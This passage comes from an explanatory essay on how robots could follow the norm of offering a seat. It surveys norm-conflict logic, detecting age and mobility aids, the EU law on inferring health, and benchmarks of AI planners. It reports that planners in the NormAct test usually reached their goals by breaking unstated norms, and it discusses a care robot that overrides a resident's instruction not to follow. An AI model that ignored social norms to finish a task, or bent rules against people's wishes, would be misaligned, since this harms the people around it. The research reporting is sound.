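| Keep the seat for the owner | The older woman, for ten minutes | 10 × 0.60 = 6.0 |
| Give the seat to the older woman | The owner, for ten minutes | 10 × 0.70 = 7.0 |

The robot keeps the seat. But if the survey had put the demand to help the older woman at 0.86 instead of 0.80, the penalty for keeping the seat would be 7.2 and the robot would give it up. A difference of 0.06 is well within the error of most surveys. If both demands are uncertain by 0.10 either way, the penalty could be anywhere from 4.0 to 8.0 for keeping the seat and from 5.0 to 9.0 for giving it up. The calculation still picks an action, but these ranges overlap too much for the choice to be reliable.

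Uncertain facts about the people on the bus can reverse the choice just as easily. If the robot is only 80 per cent sure that its owner wants to sit, the expected cost of giving up the seat falls to 0.8 × 7.0 = 5.6, which is less than 6.0. In this case, at least, the robot can simply ask him.

It can also ask somebody else. Suppose the robot turns to a healthy-looking passenger across the aisle and says that a lady here needs a seat. If he gets up, the woman takes his place, the owner takes the robot's, and the robot has violated neither norm. If he refuses, the robot is back where it started and keeps the seat for its owner. With a 60 per cent chance that he agrees, the expected cost is

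0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 6.0 = 2.4

The 60 per cent figure is also invented, but it isn't wildly optimistic. When Milgram's students asked New York riders for a seat without giving a reason, more than two-thirds stood up or made room. Even if bothering a stranger adds a penalty of 0.5, the total penalty for asking is only 2.9. Asking remains the best choice as long as the chance of success is above about 8 per cent, and no plausible error in the survey would change that.

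So the choice between the two obvious actions depends on a difference in the second decimal place, while the third action is better than both by a wide margin. A designer would do better to spend time giving the robot more actions to choose from than measuring demand more precisely. Somebody has to add those actions, because the algorithm only compares the ones on its list.

Adding up penalties can also make a long, minor violation outweigh a short, serious one. A norm with a demand of 0.55 has a weight of 0.1, but a robot that violates it for 100 minutes accumulates a penalty of 10. Its mild rudeness then counts as worse than making a man with a broken ankle stand for ten minutes. Designers can avoid such results by first ruling out actions that cause serious harm, then adding up penalties only for the remaining actions.

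### Norms that nobody could follow together

In some conflicts, an agent will break a norm whatever it does. *A Semantic Framework for Socially Adaptive Agents* (van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues, 2015) describes a robot in a care facility. A patient's family wants it to leave the room as soon as they come in, and a doctor wants it to hold a device as soon as she asks. The family comes in just as the doctor asks. An engineer might have the robot shut down whenever it is about to break a norm, but shutting down here would violate both norms, because the robot would still be in the room and would not be holding the device. A weak standard of compliance would still count the robot as having broken neither.

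Van Riemsdijk and colleagues therefore define a stronger standard, under which every step the robot takes must satisfy the norms and the robot can't get around them by stopping. They prove that a robot meets this standard if and only if it never reaches a state of conflict, and they identify three sources of conflict, all of which can occur on a bus. The norms may require something the robot can't do, such as standing up with a jammed leg. They may require and forbid the same action, like the two earlier norms about standing up on a moving bus. Or they may require two actions at once, as in the care facility.

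So some sets of norms are impossible for any robot to comply with, however clever it is. The proof also shows that if every norm only forbids particular actions, any robot can comply, because it can always wait. Requirements are safe if the robot is always able to do what they require and no two of them ever apply at the same moment. This is another argument for having robots stay off the seats while a bus fills up. "Don't sit down while anyone is standing" can't clash with other prohibitions because it is a prohibition itself, whereas "stand up when somebody needs the seat" is a requirement and can clash with many other norms.

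In this framework the robot looks only one step ahead, which saves computing time but can lead it into conflicts it could have avoided. A robot that plans further ahead could predict that taking the last free seat now may force it to choose between two people a minute later.

### Bending a rule

Sometimes a robot can follow a consistent set of rules, but doing so would clearly be wrong. In such cases, human carers tend to break a rule for the good of the person they look after. Ramanayake and Nallur gave a simulated robot a limited ability to do the same in *Implementing Pro-social Rule Bending in an Elder-care Robot Environment*.

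The robot follows an elderly resident around the house and records their daily activities, so that carers can spot signs of cognitive decline. The resident goes into the bathroom and tells the robot not to follow. Bathroom visits last ten minutes on average, but the resident may have fallen. The robot can stay outside, go in or go to its charging station.

A rule module marks going in as forbidden. The robot then compares the situation with a store of earlier cases, which an experienced carer had checked, and looks up whether breaking the rule was acceptable in the most similar ones. It breaks the rule only if those cases support doing so and the action also fits its "character", a set of priorities that whoever installs the robot can adjust. In this experiment, the resident's wellbeing had a priority of 9, and autonomy and the robot's battery had 3 each. Ramanayake and Nallur compared this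 robot with one that only followed rules and one that only added up benefits. Each step in the simulation stood for 30 seconds:

| What the resident did | Rules only | Benefits only | Rule bending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Came out after 10 minutes | Stayed outside | Stayed outside | Stayed outside |
| Never came out | Stayed outside | Went in at step 271 | Went in at step 43 |
| Came out after 20 minutes | Stayed outside | Stayed outside | Went in at step 43 |

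If a resident had collapsed, the rule-bending robot would have arrived almost two hours before the one that added up benefits, and the rule-following robot would never have arrived. Ramanayake and Nallur acknowledge that the rule-bending robot also walked in needlessly on a resident who was merely slow. They count it as a success that the robot went in sooner, at step 23, when the resident had a history of bathroom accidents, but that resident, too, was taking only the average ten minutes.

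The comparison is a little unfair to rules. The rule-following robot failed because its designers deliberately gave it an incomplete set of rules, without a clause such as "unless the resident has been inside for more than 15 minutes". With that clause, it would have behaved much like the rule-bending robot, and the resident could have read the rule beforehand and objected. Bending rules is more useful when nobody thought of the exception in advance. The experiment also left out knocking and asking whether everything is all right, which most people would do first.

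Ramanayake and Nallur (2024), in *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, apply the method to a robot that reminds residents to take their medicine. When a resident acknowledges the reminder but doesn't take the pill, the robot can report this to a care worker, record it and move on, or remind her again. One of its rules requires it to report, but it may bend that rule if the carer's past judgements support doing so and its character settings allow it. Those settings now include how much risk it may take. Changing a few settings can make the same robot suit a different care home, while rewriting its rules for each home would be slow and expensive.

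On a bus, a robot with this ability might sensibly make a second offer to a man who had declined the first but had since turned pale and begun to sway. However, whoever controls the settings also controls which rules the robot bends and for whom. If an owner set the owner's comfort to 9 and everybody else's to 3, the robot would make exceptions that let it keep its seat. The bus operator should therefore control the settings that affect other passengers, and the robot should record every rule it bends.

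### Robots that negotiate for their owners

If two people each have an assistive robot and both need the last free seat, the robots could settle between themselves who gets it. *RobEthiChor* (Memon, Filippone and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to do this and illustrates it with an airport lift that has room for only one wheelchair.

Alice has injured her leg. Bob is elderly and late for his flight. Each has used an app to rate how willing they are to give way to different kinds of people. Alice has given 2 points to elderly people and 5 to people in an emergency, and her own needs come to 4 points. Bob's robot first says that he is elderly. Alice's robot accepts only offers with a positive score, so it calculates 2 − 4 = −2 and refuses. It replies that Alice is injured, but Bob's robot doesn't give way either. Bob's robot then adds that his flight is about to leave, which counts as an emergency.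 The score is now 2 + 5 − 4 = 3, so Alice's robot lets Bob go first.

Each robot judges the other side's needs by its own user's grades, so Alice gives way because of her own values. The grades stay private, and the robots disclose their users' conditions one at a time to reveal no more than they have to. If they have nothing left to disclose and still disagree, they apply a fixed rule such as first come, first served.

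Memon and colleagues ran the system on 45 pairings of invented users, four times each. The robots reached agreement in 77.8 per cent of runs in an airport setting and 73.3 per cent in a hospital, after about two-thirds of a second on average. Each pair had the same outcome every time, so the percentages represent 35 and 33 of the 45 pairs. The outcomes also matched those the researchers had worked out beforehand from the users' grades. This shows that the software works as designed, but not that real people would be happy with the results.

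Some users would probably be selfish or dishonest. A user who gives 0 points to everybody else's needs will never give way, so they tend to get the seat in a dispute with a generous user. Users also report their own conditions, and the exchange of offers doesn't prevent them from falsely claiming an injury. The bus operator could solve the first problem by setting the same grades for everyone, but that would leave little to negotiate. The exchange would become a quick way for two robots to compare their owners' needs, which may be enough for a bus.

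A harder problem is that the method covers only two robots and the people they act for. Two assistive robots could agree on which of their owners should have the last seat while the woman of 80 in the earlier example, who has no robot, is left standing. Before trying to agree, each robot should have to check whether a passenger without a robot needs the seat more.

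## Recognising who needs the seat

Version 4 of the seat rule depends on facts about other people. Somebody has to be standing, might like to sit, and must not have declined the seat or be about to get off. In the post-office simulation, a person entered such facts by hand. A robot on a real bus has to infer them from its sensors, and how well it can do so varies a great deal from one fact to the next:

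| How much shows | Facts about a passenger | What could mislead a robot |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | Standing or sitting; using a wheelchair, walker, crutches or cane | Other passengers block the view; an umbrella looks like a cane |
| Partly visible | Age, late pregnancy, unsteadiness, fatigue | Dyed hair, a winter coat, a lurching bus, a bored expression |
| Invisible | Early pregnancy, pain, heart disease, dialysis, a wish to stand | Nothing on the outside gives it away |

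The features a camera detects most easily don't always show who needs a seat. A wheelchair is large and distinctive, but its user already has a seat and needs the wheelchair bay instead. The man with diarrhoea on the Taipei metro looked healthy but badly needed a seat.

A wish to stand is invisible too, but the robot can sometimes infer it from what a passenger does. Someone who walks past two empty seats and leans against the window probably prefers to stand. But if the bus was full when a passenger got on, the robot can't infer a preference from the fact that she is standing. It therefore helps if the robot remembers which seats were free when each passenger boarded.

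### Estimating age from a face

Companies already sell software that estimates a person's age from a photo. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests such software continuously, and *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) reports the results, with updates up to August 2025. The tests draw on about eleven million photos from visa applications, arrests, border crossings and immigration offices. The main measure is the mean absolute error, the average number of years by which estimates are too high or too low.

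Most public discussion of these tests concerns teenagers, because shops and websites want to know who is under 18. For a bus seat, the other end of the scale matters. These are the errors, in years, of four of the algorithms on visa photos:

| True age | Idemia (002) | Incode (001) | Cognitec (000) | Neurotechnology (000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| 40 | 3.7 | 4.3 | 3.0 | 6.1 |
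| 60 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| 70 | 3.9 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 8.1 |
| 80 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 6.3 | 15.2 |
| 85 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 7.7 | 19.3 |

Two of the four algorithms are about as accurate for 80-year-olds as for 20-year-olds. The Neurotechnology algorithm does well on 20-year-olds, but practically none of its estimates for 80-year-olds came within three years, and on average it estimated their age at about 65. A designer who chose an algorithm by its results on young adults could easily pick one that hardly ever recognises very old people as very old.

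Even a good algorithm would have trouble with a rule that began at a fixed age. At 65, Idemia's estimates were within three years of the true age for only 47 per cent of photos, so a robot with a cut-off at 65 would often misclassify people in their early and late sixties. Some software also gives no estimate for certain photos. An algorithm from Jumio failed on 1.3 per cent of 40-year-olds and 6.6 per cent of 80-year-olds. Under the closed-world assumption, a robot would treat those 80-year-olds as not old.

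Accuracy also differs between groups of people. *FATE*, Hanaoka's 2025 slides on the same tests, gives errors for people aged 14 to 30 in good-quality photos, using country of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity. The lowest error was 1.8 years, for men from Eastern Europe, and the highest was 3.3 years, for women from East Africa. Errors were generally larger for women than for men. Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut*, which covers the February 2026 update, reports that a ROC algorithm had an error of 2.5 years for South Asian women, the lowest of any submission. By May, both the average errors and the gaps between groups were falling among the newest entries, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. The gaps may not be as small among people of 75, whose ages matter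 more when deciding whether to give up a seat.

The visa photos make the software look more accurate than it would be on a bus. In NIST (2026), they have an average of 69 pixels between the eyes. Photos from border crossings, which an officer takes with a webcam, average 38 and often have poor lighting or a turned head. Most of the algorithms did worse on the border photos. Glasses also shifted the estimates, upwards for some algorithms and downwards for others. A robot on a bus would have to cope with all of these problems at once, along with hats, masks and people facing the window.

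### Detecting mobility aids and pregnancy

Robots have been able to detect mobility aids for nearly a decade. In *Deep Detection of People and their Mobility Aids for a Hospital Robot*, Vasquez, Kollmitz and colleagues (2017) presented a system that tracks people with a depth camera and sorts them into five categories: pedestrians, people in wheelchairs, people in wheelchairs with somebody pushing, people on crutches and people with walkers. They wanted the robot to identify people who might need more cautious treatment. They also published more than 17,000 labelled images from a hospital, where mobility aids are common and the floor is still, unlike on a moving bus or train.

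In *PMMA*, Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) filmed volunteers with wheelchairs, walkers and canes in an outdoor car park in Montreal, labelled over 28,000 images with nine categories, and trained seven detectors on them. A detector draws a box around each person and assigns the box a category. The usual score, average precision, combines what share of these boxes are right with what share of the people in each category the detector finds. When a box had to overlap the true one by at least half, the best detector scored 73.9 per cent and the worst 55.6. Under stricter overlap requirements, the best score was 49.5 per cent.

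The first set of figures is more relevant to a bus, since a robot doesn't need a person's exact outline to offer them a seat. A designer would still have to measure how often the detector misses a cane and how often it reports one that isn't there, because a score of 73.9 does not mean that it was right about 73.9 per cent of people.

Real passengers would probably be harder to classify. Liu and colleagues filmed everything on one day, with three wheelchairs, two walkers and two canes, so a detector could do well partly by learning what those seven objects look like. The volunteers were graduate students acting as people who need these aids, and someone who depends on a cane may lean on it differently, or hook it over an arm to hold on to the pole.

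Ordinary cameras also work poorly in the dark and raise privacy concerns. Ni, Kühnel and Jiang (2025), in *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction*, mounted eight thermal cameras at a road junction and labelled 11,196 images from all four seasons. Thermal images work at night and make faces hard to recognise. The detector distinguishes wheelchairs, walkers, crutches, walking sticks and white canes, as well as burdens such as luggage and pushchairs, and Ni and colleagues report that it outperforms existing detectors. But people with mobility aids were much rarer in the images than other pedestrians, so a detector trained on them has few examples to learn from. Ni and colleagues also note that the user's body often hides part of the aid. Aids would be hidden even more often in a crowded aisle.

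There is much less evidence on detecting pregnancy. None of these three datasets has a category for it, so their results don't measure how well a camera would detect it. The experiment on the Milan metro suggests that even people can overlook it. A system trained to look for a large belly would also flag people who aren't pregnant, and it would miss pregnancies in the early months, when nausea and faintness can make standing miserable.

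### From a detection to a probability

Suppose that engineers overcome these difficulties and build a detector that is right 90 per cent of the time, both for people who need a seat and for people who don't. Suppose also that 5 per cent of standing passengers need one. Both figures are invented. Out of 1,000 standing passengers:

| | Need a seat | Don't need one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector flags them | 45 | 95 | 140 |
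| Detector doesn't flag them | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Of the 140 people the detector flags, only 45 need a seat, which is about 32 per cent. The detector makes mistakes about only a tenth of the people who don't need one, but there are so many of them that those mistakes outnumber its successes. The general formula is Bayes' rule. If b is the share of people who need a seat, s the chance that the detector flags someone who does and f the chance that it flags someone who doesn't, then

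P(need | flag) = b·s / (b·s + (1 − b)·f)

If 5 per cent of passengers need a seat, and a detector flags 90 per cent of those who do and 10 per cent of those who don't, then 32 per cent of its flags are correct (0.045 / 0.140). On a bus that stops outside a hospital, 20 per cent of passengers might need a seat, and 69 per cent of the same detector's flags would then be correct. A robot should therefore take account of the route and the time of day as well as the person in front of it.

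Combining several signs can also help. If a second, equally accurate detector uses an unrelated sign and also flags the passenger, the probability that the passenger needs the seat rises from 32 to 81 per cent. But real signs are seldom unrelated. Grey hair and a lined face are both signs of age, so a robot that counted them as separate evidence of need would greatly overestimate that probability.

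### When an offer is worth making

A probability of 32 per cent sounds like a poor reason to act. Whether it is depends on what happens when the robot is right and when it is wrong. Let B be the benefit of offering the seat to someone who needs it, compared with not offering, and let C be the cost of offering it to someone who doesn't. If p is the probability that the person needs the seat, an offer is worth

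p·B − (1 − p)·C

on average, and making no offer is worth zero. The robot should make the offer when the first amount is greater than zero:

p·B > (1 − p)·C
p·(B + C) > C
p > C / (B + C)

If B is 4 on an arbitrary scale and the harm of a mistaken offer is 1, the threshold is 1 / 5 = 0.2, so the robot should offer its seat to the passenger with a 32 per cent chance of needing it. If the harm is 6, the threshold is 6 / 10 = 0.6, and the robot should not offer.

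The cost C depends mostly on how the robot makes the offer. "You look pregnant, please take my seat" can humiliate someone who isn't pregnant and expose the pregnancy of someone who hasn't told anyone, so C might well be 6. "Would you like to sit?" implies much less, because people say it for all sorts of reasons. If the robot stands up and moves away without speaking or looking at anyone, it makes no claim about anyone's body, and a person who doesn't want the seat can ignore it. The robot also loses almost nothing, so C might be as low as 0.1.

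At that level of harm, the threshold is 0.1 / 4.1, or about 2.4 per cent. Because 5 per cent of standing passengers need a seat, which is already above the threshold, the robot should give up its seat whenever anyone is standing, without first trying to detect anything about them. The less harm a mistaken offer does, the less information the robot needs about passengers' health or age.

Ni and colleagues designed their traffic lights on a similar principle. When the detector finds someone with a walking impairment on the crossing, the light stays green for up to six seconds longer. If the detection is mistaken, some drivers wait a few extra seconds, and the pedestrian does not find out how the system classified them.

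With silence, the seat may go to the wrong person. If a teenager takes it half the time, B falls from 4 to 2 and the threshold rises to about 4.8 per cent, just below the 5 per cent who need a seat. A general question, such as "Would anyone like this seat?", at least makes sure everybody notices the seat.

Detection is still useful for deciding whom to ask first when there is one seat and ten people are standing. A flagged passenger has a 32 per cent chance of needing the seat, about six times the 5 per cent chance for a passenger picked at random.

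For some actions, a designer should require a much higher probability that someone needs the seat. For example, if the robot mistakenly asks a seated passenger to get up for somebody else, the passenger loses a seat and the other person may be embarrassed.

### Beliefs that come in degrees

The rules in the earlier sections can't use these probabilities, because their predicates are either true or false. In *Reasoning About Norms under Uncertainty in Dynamic Environments*, Criado, Argente and colleagues designed a type of agent that can. They call it n-BDI, for norms, beliefs, desires and intentions. Each of the agent's beliefs has a degree of certainty between 0 and 1.

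Their example is a firefighter in a burning building, under a norm that obliges firefighters to abort a rescue when it becomes too risky. The agent calculates how relevant the norm is by multiplying three numbers:

- the norm's salience, or importance in the community: 0.64
- the certainty that its condition holds, here that the rescue is too risky: 0.5
- the certainty that the norm applies to this agent, who is definitely a firefighter: 1

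The result is 0.64 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.32. The agent then compares the expected consequences of obeying and disobeying, weighting each by its likelihood and desirability. If obeying scores higher by more than a set margin, the agent forms a desire to obey, whose strength depends partly on the norm's relevance.

A seat norm with a salience of 0.8 (another invented figure) and a passenger with a 32 per cent chance of needing the seat would give a relevance of 0.8 × 0.32 × 1, or about 0.26. This is clearly better than recording the passenger as "in need" or "not in need", and it keeps doubts about the passenger separate from doubts about the norm. But the certainty that the condition holds affects only the strength of the desire, not whether the agent decides to obey. A designer would need to add the threshold from the previous calculation to stop a robot from making offers with serious downsides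 on weak evidence.

The way the agent combines expert ratings would also cause trouble on a bus. It gets the salience of a norm from several experts and gives less weight to anyone who disagrees with the rest. In the firefighter example, the experts' ratings are 0.75, 0.2 and 0.8. The agent gives the second expert the least weight, so the result is 0.64 instead of the plain average of 0.58. This is sensible if the odd one out is mistaken. But if two ordinary riders rated the seat norm at 0.3 and a disabled passenger rated it at 0.9, the same formula would lower the result from 0.50 to 0.43, because it would give the least weight to the person who knows most about the matter.

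When the agent suspects that a norm no longer applies, it subtracts the certainty of that suspicion from the norm's relevance. If the robot thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the passenger is about to get off, it subtracts 0.30 from the norm's relevance of 0.26, gets a negative number and drops the norm, even though there is a 70 per cent chance that she is staying on. Multiplying 0.26 by 0.7 would give a more reasonable relevance of 0.18.

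### Signals that people choose to give

A robot can look for a sign that a passenger has chosen to show, instead of guessing at the passenger's health. Transport for London has given "Baby on board!" badges to pregnant women since 2005. In 2016 it tried a similar badge, reading "Please offer me a seat", for people with hidden disabilities and illnesses. About 1,200 people took part and reported that the badge made about 70% of their journeys easier. The trial was successful enough that Transport for London made the badge permanent the next year, but the results relied on reports from volunteers, who probably hoped the badge would work.

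Japan has a more general sign, the Help Mark, which the Tokyo government introduced in 2012. It is a red tag with a white cross and heart that people hang on their bags, and it covers conditions including artificial joints, internal illnesses and early pregnancy. The tag doesn't reveal which condition the wearer has, but it gives a robot all the information it needs.

In 2016, Busan, in South Korea, tested a signal that machines can receive directly. On a light railway line, 500 pregnant women carried small Bluetooth beacons. When one of them came near a priority seat, a pink light beside it flashed, so she didn't have to ask for the seat. The seated passenger still had to decide to get up. A robot could receive the beacon's signal and give up its seat without a flashing light, which would be more discreet for the woman.

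A badge is strong evidence that a passenger needs a seat, but the lack of one is very weak evidence that they don't. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 5 per cent of standing passengers need a seat, and that badges are worn by 20 per cent of them and by one in 1,000 of the other passengers. A standing passenger with a badge then has a 91 per cent chance of needing a seat, while for one without a badge the chance only falls from 5 to 4 per cent. A robot that offered its seat only to people with badges would fail four-fifths of those who need it, including those who have never heard of the scheme, left the badge on another coat or don't want strangers to know.

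Beacons have the same weakness, and Ni and colleagues give it as a reason for using cameras. Earlier designs for traffic lights relied on a phone app or a device from the local authorities, which people had to obtain and always carry. A camera works for people who have never signed up for anything, but they also haven't agreed to let it classify them.

An agent can avoid most of these problems by asking. "Would you like to sit?" works for passengers who are in early pregnancy, have a heart condition or have just finished a 12-hour shift, and for those who would rather stand. Nobody needs to register or explain. The agent should also ask with a gesture or a lit sign, because some passengers can't hear the question and others don't speak the language. Passengers may refuse out of politeness even when they need the seat, but they know far more about their own condition than a detector can measure.

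### What European law says about inferring health

In the European Union, a robot's operator may have no legal right to guess who is ill or pregnant, even if the guess is accurate. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats health data as a special category, which organisations may process only under a short list of exceptions. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this protection covers information that reveals a sensitive fact only indirectly, and in 2023 it added that the information doesn't have to be correct. A robot that classified a passenger as pregnant would therefore almost certainly be processing health data, even if she wasn't pregnant.

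The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, explains in its guidelines on video devices that footage of someone in a wheelchair is not automatically health data, but becomes so when an operator processes it to deduce something about the person's health. A robot that detects a wheelchair to avoid it therefore carries less legal risk than one that uses the same detector to label the passenger as disabled. Deleting the label a second later reduces the risk to the passenger, but the robot has still processed the data.

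The exceptions don't help much with strangers on a bus. One is explicit consent, which a robot can't collect from everybody who gets on. Another covers data that people have plainly made public themselves. According to the Board, walking into view of a camera doesn't count. Wearing a badge to request a seat comes much closer, because the wearer has deliberately shown it to everyone on board. With a beacon, the operator can ask for consent when the passenger registers.

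The EU's AI Act adds rules for systems that use biometric data, such as images of faces, to sort people into categories. It bans some of these systems outright, including those that infer race, religion or sexual orientation. The ban doesn't list health, pregnancy or age, but the Act treats biometric sorting by sensitive or protected characteristics as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management and human oversight. Software that picks out older or disabled passengers by their faces or bodies would probably count as high-risk, and its operator would also have to tell passengers about it. The Act's separate rules on recognising emotions don't cover tiredness and pain, which it counts as physical states, but the GDPR's rules on health data might.

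None of this prevents a robot from noticing that someone is standing and asking whether they would like to sit. It still needs a lawful reason to run its cameras, but it doesn't need to infer anything about anyone's health. Version 5 of the rule is written with that in mind:

```
IF   the robot is in a seat or about to take one
AND  X is standing, or the robot cannot tell whether X is standing
AND  the probability that X would like the seat exceeds C / (B + C)
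AND  there is no other free seat that X can safely reach
AND  X has not declined the seat and is not about to leave
THEN offer the seat to X without giving a reason,
     starting with anyone who has signalled a need
```

The last line used to read "starting with whoever seems to need it most", which would make the robot go back to judging people's health by their looks. If several people are standing and none of them has given a signal, the robot can ask them all. A quick teenager may then answer before a man with a bad hip does. If this happens often, an operator could have the robot wait a few seconds before giving anyone the seat, or could ask passengers whether they would accept a camera that detects canes.

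## Recognising that a situation calls for the norm

Version 5 of the seat rule has no effect until something makes the robot check it. A useful robot also has errands to run and hundreds of other norms to follow, and Malle and colleagues warn that comparing every action it considers with every norm it has could quickly become too much to compute. The robot therefore has to pick out the few norms that matter at the moment. In this step, called norm activation, features of the situation cause a norm to influence what the agent does.

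People sometimes fail at it too, as the Milan metro passengers probably did on the rides without Batman.

### Two routes from a scene to a norm

An agent can first work out what kind of situation it is in and then load the norms for that situation. Malle and colleagues list clues it would use, such as the room, the time of day, the event, who is present in what role, and the agent's own role. No single clue has to be decisive. Buses and waiting rooms both have rows of seats, so seeing them doesn't help the agent tell which it is in. But if 95 per cent of buses and 2 per cent of waiting rooms have floor-to-ceiling poles (invented figures), seeing a pole raises the probability of a bus from 50 to 98 per cent.

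It makes sense for an agent to load norms by context, because most of the norms that people name for an everyday scene apply only in that scene. In early research by Malle and colleagues, the figure was 95 per cent.

In the other route, single features, such as a chair, somebody else's phone or a person giving a speech, activate their own norms directly. The agent never classifies the setting it is in, and relies on the right features occurring together.

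The two routes give the same result on a full bus, but different results in a waiting room and on an empty bus:

| Scene | Classify the context | React to single features |
|---|---|---|
| A full bus with an older man standing | The robot recognises a bus and loads the seat norm | An occupied seat and a standing person activate the seat norm |
| A clinic waiting room with every chair taken | The robot loads the seat norm only if somebody listed it under waiting rooms | The same features activate the norm again |
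| An empty bus at its first stop | The robot loads the seat norm before anybody needs it | Nothing happens, because nobody is standing |

A robot that learns which norms belong to which contexts can miss the seat norm in a waiting room. People asked about waiting rooms might mention taking a number and talking quietly, but forget about giving up a seat. The robot would then associate the seat norm only with buses and stay seated while a man on crutches stood in front of it. A robot that recognises features of the situation could apply the norm in the waiting room without being taught to, but it would also apply the norm where it doesn't belong. In a classroom, the pupils are sitting and an older person is standing at the front, so a robot that reacted only to those features would offer the teacher a chair in the middle of the lesson.

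On the empty bus, the context route works better. A robot that reacts only to what it sees has no reason to avoid the priority seat by the door, so it sits there and has to get up three stops later, possibly while the bus is moving. A robot that has already loaded the seat norm can plan ahead and stand or go to the back.

Malle and colleagues suggest that the routes can correct each other. Suppose the robot boards a funicular, having never seen one before. The seats and poles activate norms such as offering a seat and letting people off first. Few situations call for both, so the robot guesses that it is on public transport. It uses this guess to decide what to look for next, such as priority signs, and to predict further norms, which it can test by watching the other passengers.

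In 2019, they thought no machine could recognise the relations that define a context (who is doing what, in what role and where), and they advised using robots in places where few contexts occur, such as nursing homes. Multimodal language models, which take in pictures as well as text, can now describe such scenes, and developers use them as planners. But these models have no separate step at which they load norms, so the only way to find out whether a model will apply a norm is to test it.

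### Questions about norms

Models do well on the seat norm when asked about it. In *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu (2026) gave five models stories about five norms, including offering a seat to an elderly person. Each norm had six stories. In two, a character followed the norm, with or without praise. In the other four, the character broke it and met with silence, gentle advice or a scolding, and in the last of these a bystander also punished the people who had let the violation pass. Each story appeared as a text of about 100 words and as a four-panel comic strip. The models answered eight questions about each version, such as what the norm was and whether anybody had broken it.

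The models answered 95.33 per cent of the questions correctly from the texts and 83.58 per cent from the comics. GPT-4o did best, with 98.75 and 92.5 per cent. Seat-offering seemed to be the hardest norm to read from pictures, though Chowdhury and colleagues suspect that the comics showed it badly. Six of the eight questions needed only a yes or no, so the scores are less impressive than they look. Even so, these were fairly old models, and they had clearly learned something about the norm.

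*EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) sets a harder test, using real first-person video and conflicting norms. In one clip, a hiking partner is stuck in the mud, and helping conflicts with keeping a safe distance. The benchmark has 1,853 questions about 1,077 clips. A model chooses the most appropriate of five next actions, then the best justification for it. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best model, got both right 53.7 per cent of the time, compared with 92.4 per cent for people. Without the video, its score fell to 22.1 per cent, which is worse than always picking the same option.

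Rezaei and colleagues also read the models' reasoning on 100 representative tasks. More than 70 per cent of the errors came from reasoning about norms, mostly from misjudging which actions were sensible at all, and fewer than a quarter came from misperceiving the scene. The better models made relatively more mistakes about which of two norms should take priority, and so did people.

Both tests reveal that there is a norm to find, but a robot on a bus gets no such hint because its owner only tells it to go to the pharmacy.

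### Acting when nobody mentions the norm

Zhao and colleagues built *NormAct* to test planners that aren't told about the norm. Each of its 550 simulated scenes has an ordinary goal that a planner can reach by following the norm or by breaking it. In one scene, the goal is to get to a bin across the road, and a marked crossing is in view. The scenes cover eleven tasks, with 50 scenes each, including queueing, keeping out of private rooms and washing a used bowl.

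The planner receives a first-person picture, a copy of the picture with numbered objects, the goal, and a list of 18 actions such as sitting down, taking an object or speaking to somebody. It returns a sequence of actions, observes their effect on the scene, and has at most three rounds to finish. One check tests whether it reached the goal, and another tests whether it followed the norm on the way. Only the actions count, so a planner that writes about the need to queue but then walks to the front fails the norm check.

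Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro on every scene with three different prompts. For the bin, the first prompt gave only the destination, the second added a request to follow traffic rules, and the third told the planner to use the crosswalk. Each prompt therefore had 1,650 trials:

| Prompt | Followed the norm | Followed the norm and reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
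| Goal only | 24.7% | 20.3% |
| Goal and a broad reminder | 43.9% | 34.5% |
| Goal and the specific rule | 63.8% | 50.6% |

When given only the goal, the planners achieved it in 67.4 per cent of trials. The most common outcome, in 779 trials (almost half), was achieving the goal by breaking the norm. Compliance rose by 19 points with the broad reminder, even though it did not specify which rule applied, so the planners must already have known many of the rules and failed to use them.

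The averages hide large differences between tasks. These are the shares of trials in which the planners followed the norm:

| Task | Goal only | Broad reminder | Specific rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving priority to an elder | 7.3% | 32.0% | 49.3% |
| Giving way | 38.0% | 90.0% | 97.0% |
| Queueing | 9.3% | 35.3% | 32.0% |
| Avoiding private rooms | 0.7% | 16.7% | 71.3% |
| Washing used dishes | 0.0% | 0.0% | 42.7% |
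| Not interrupting a conversation | 68.7% | 74.0% | 92.7% |

The zero for dishes may partly reflect how an episode ends. The goal is to eat some bread, and the episode stops when the planner decides it has finished, possibly before it has washed the bowl. Returning a mop to its place also scored 0.0 per cent without a cue. Leaving the dishes unwashed is still a failure, but the planner can fail this way without ever weighing the norm against other considerations.

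### A bench and a tired grandparent

The elder task comes closest to the seat norm. The planner is out shopping with its grandparent, both are a bit tired, and there is limited room to rest nearby. To comply, the planner must invite the grandparent to sit and not sit down first. Version 4 of the rule covered this case by adding "or about to take one". Without a cue, the planners complied in 11 of 150 trials.

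The prompt said that the grandparent was tired, so the task didn't require judging who needed a seat. It also said that the planner was tired, which gave the planner a claim to the bench that a real robot wouldn't have. A robot that followed its instructions literally would treat itself as one of two tired people with one bench, and would sit down.

Even with the specific rule, the planners complied only about half the time. The rule was rather vague, however, telling them to give priority to the needs of elderly people without mentioning sitting or speaking, but the scoring required a spoken invitation. A planner that stood beside the bench and left it free would have failed, although on a bus this can be the most tactful thing to do.

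In "Giving way", the planner's goal is to get a teddy bear lying in a yard, and another person is close to the bear. The planner complies if it speaks to that person before going for the bear, or if it leaves the bear alone. The score of 90 per cent after a broad reminder shows that planners readily speak first when a prompt encourages politeness. Despite the name, this has little to do with yielding a seat or a path.

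### Scene facts and general norms

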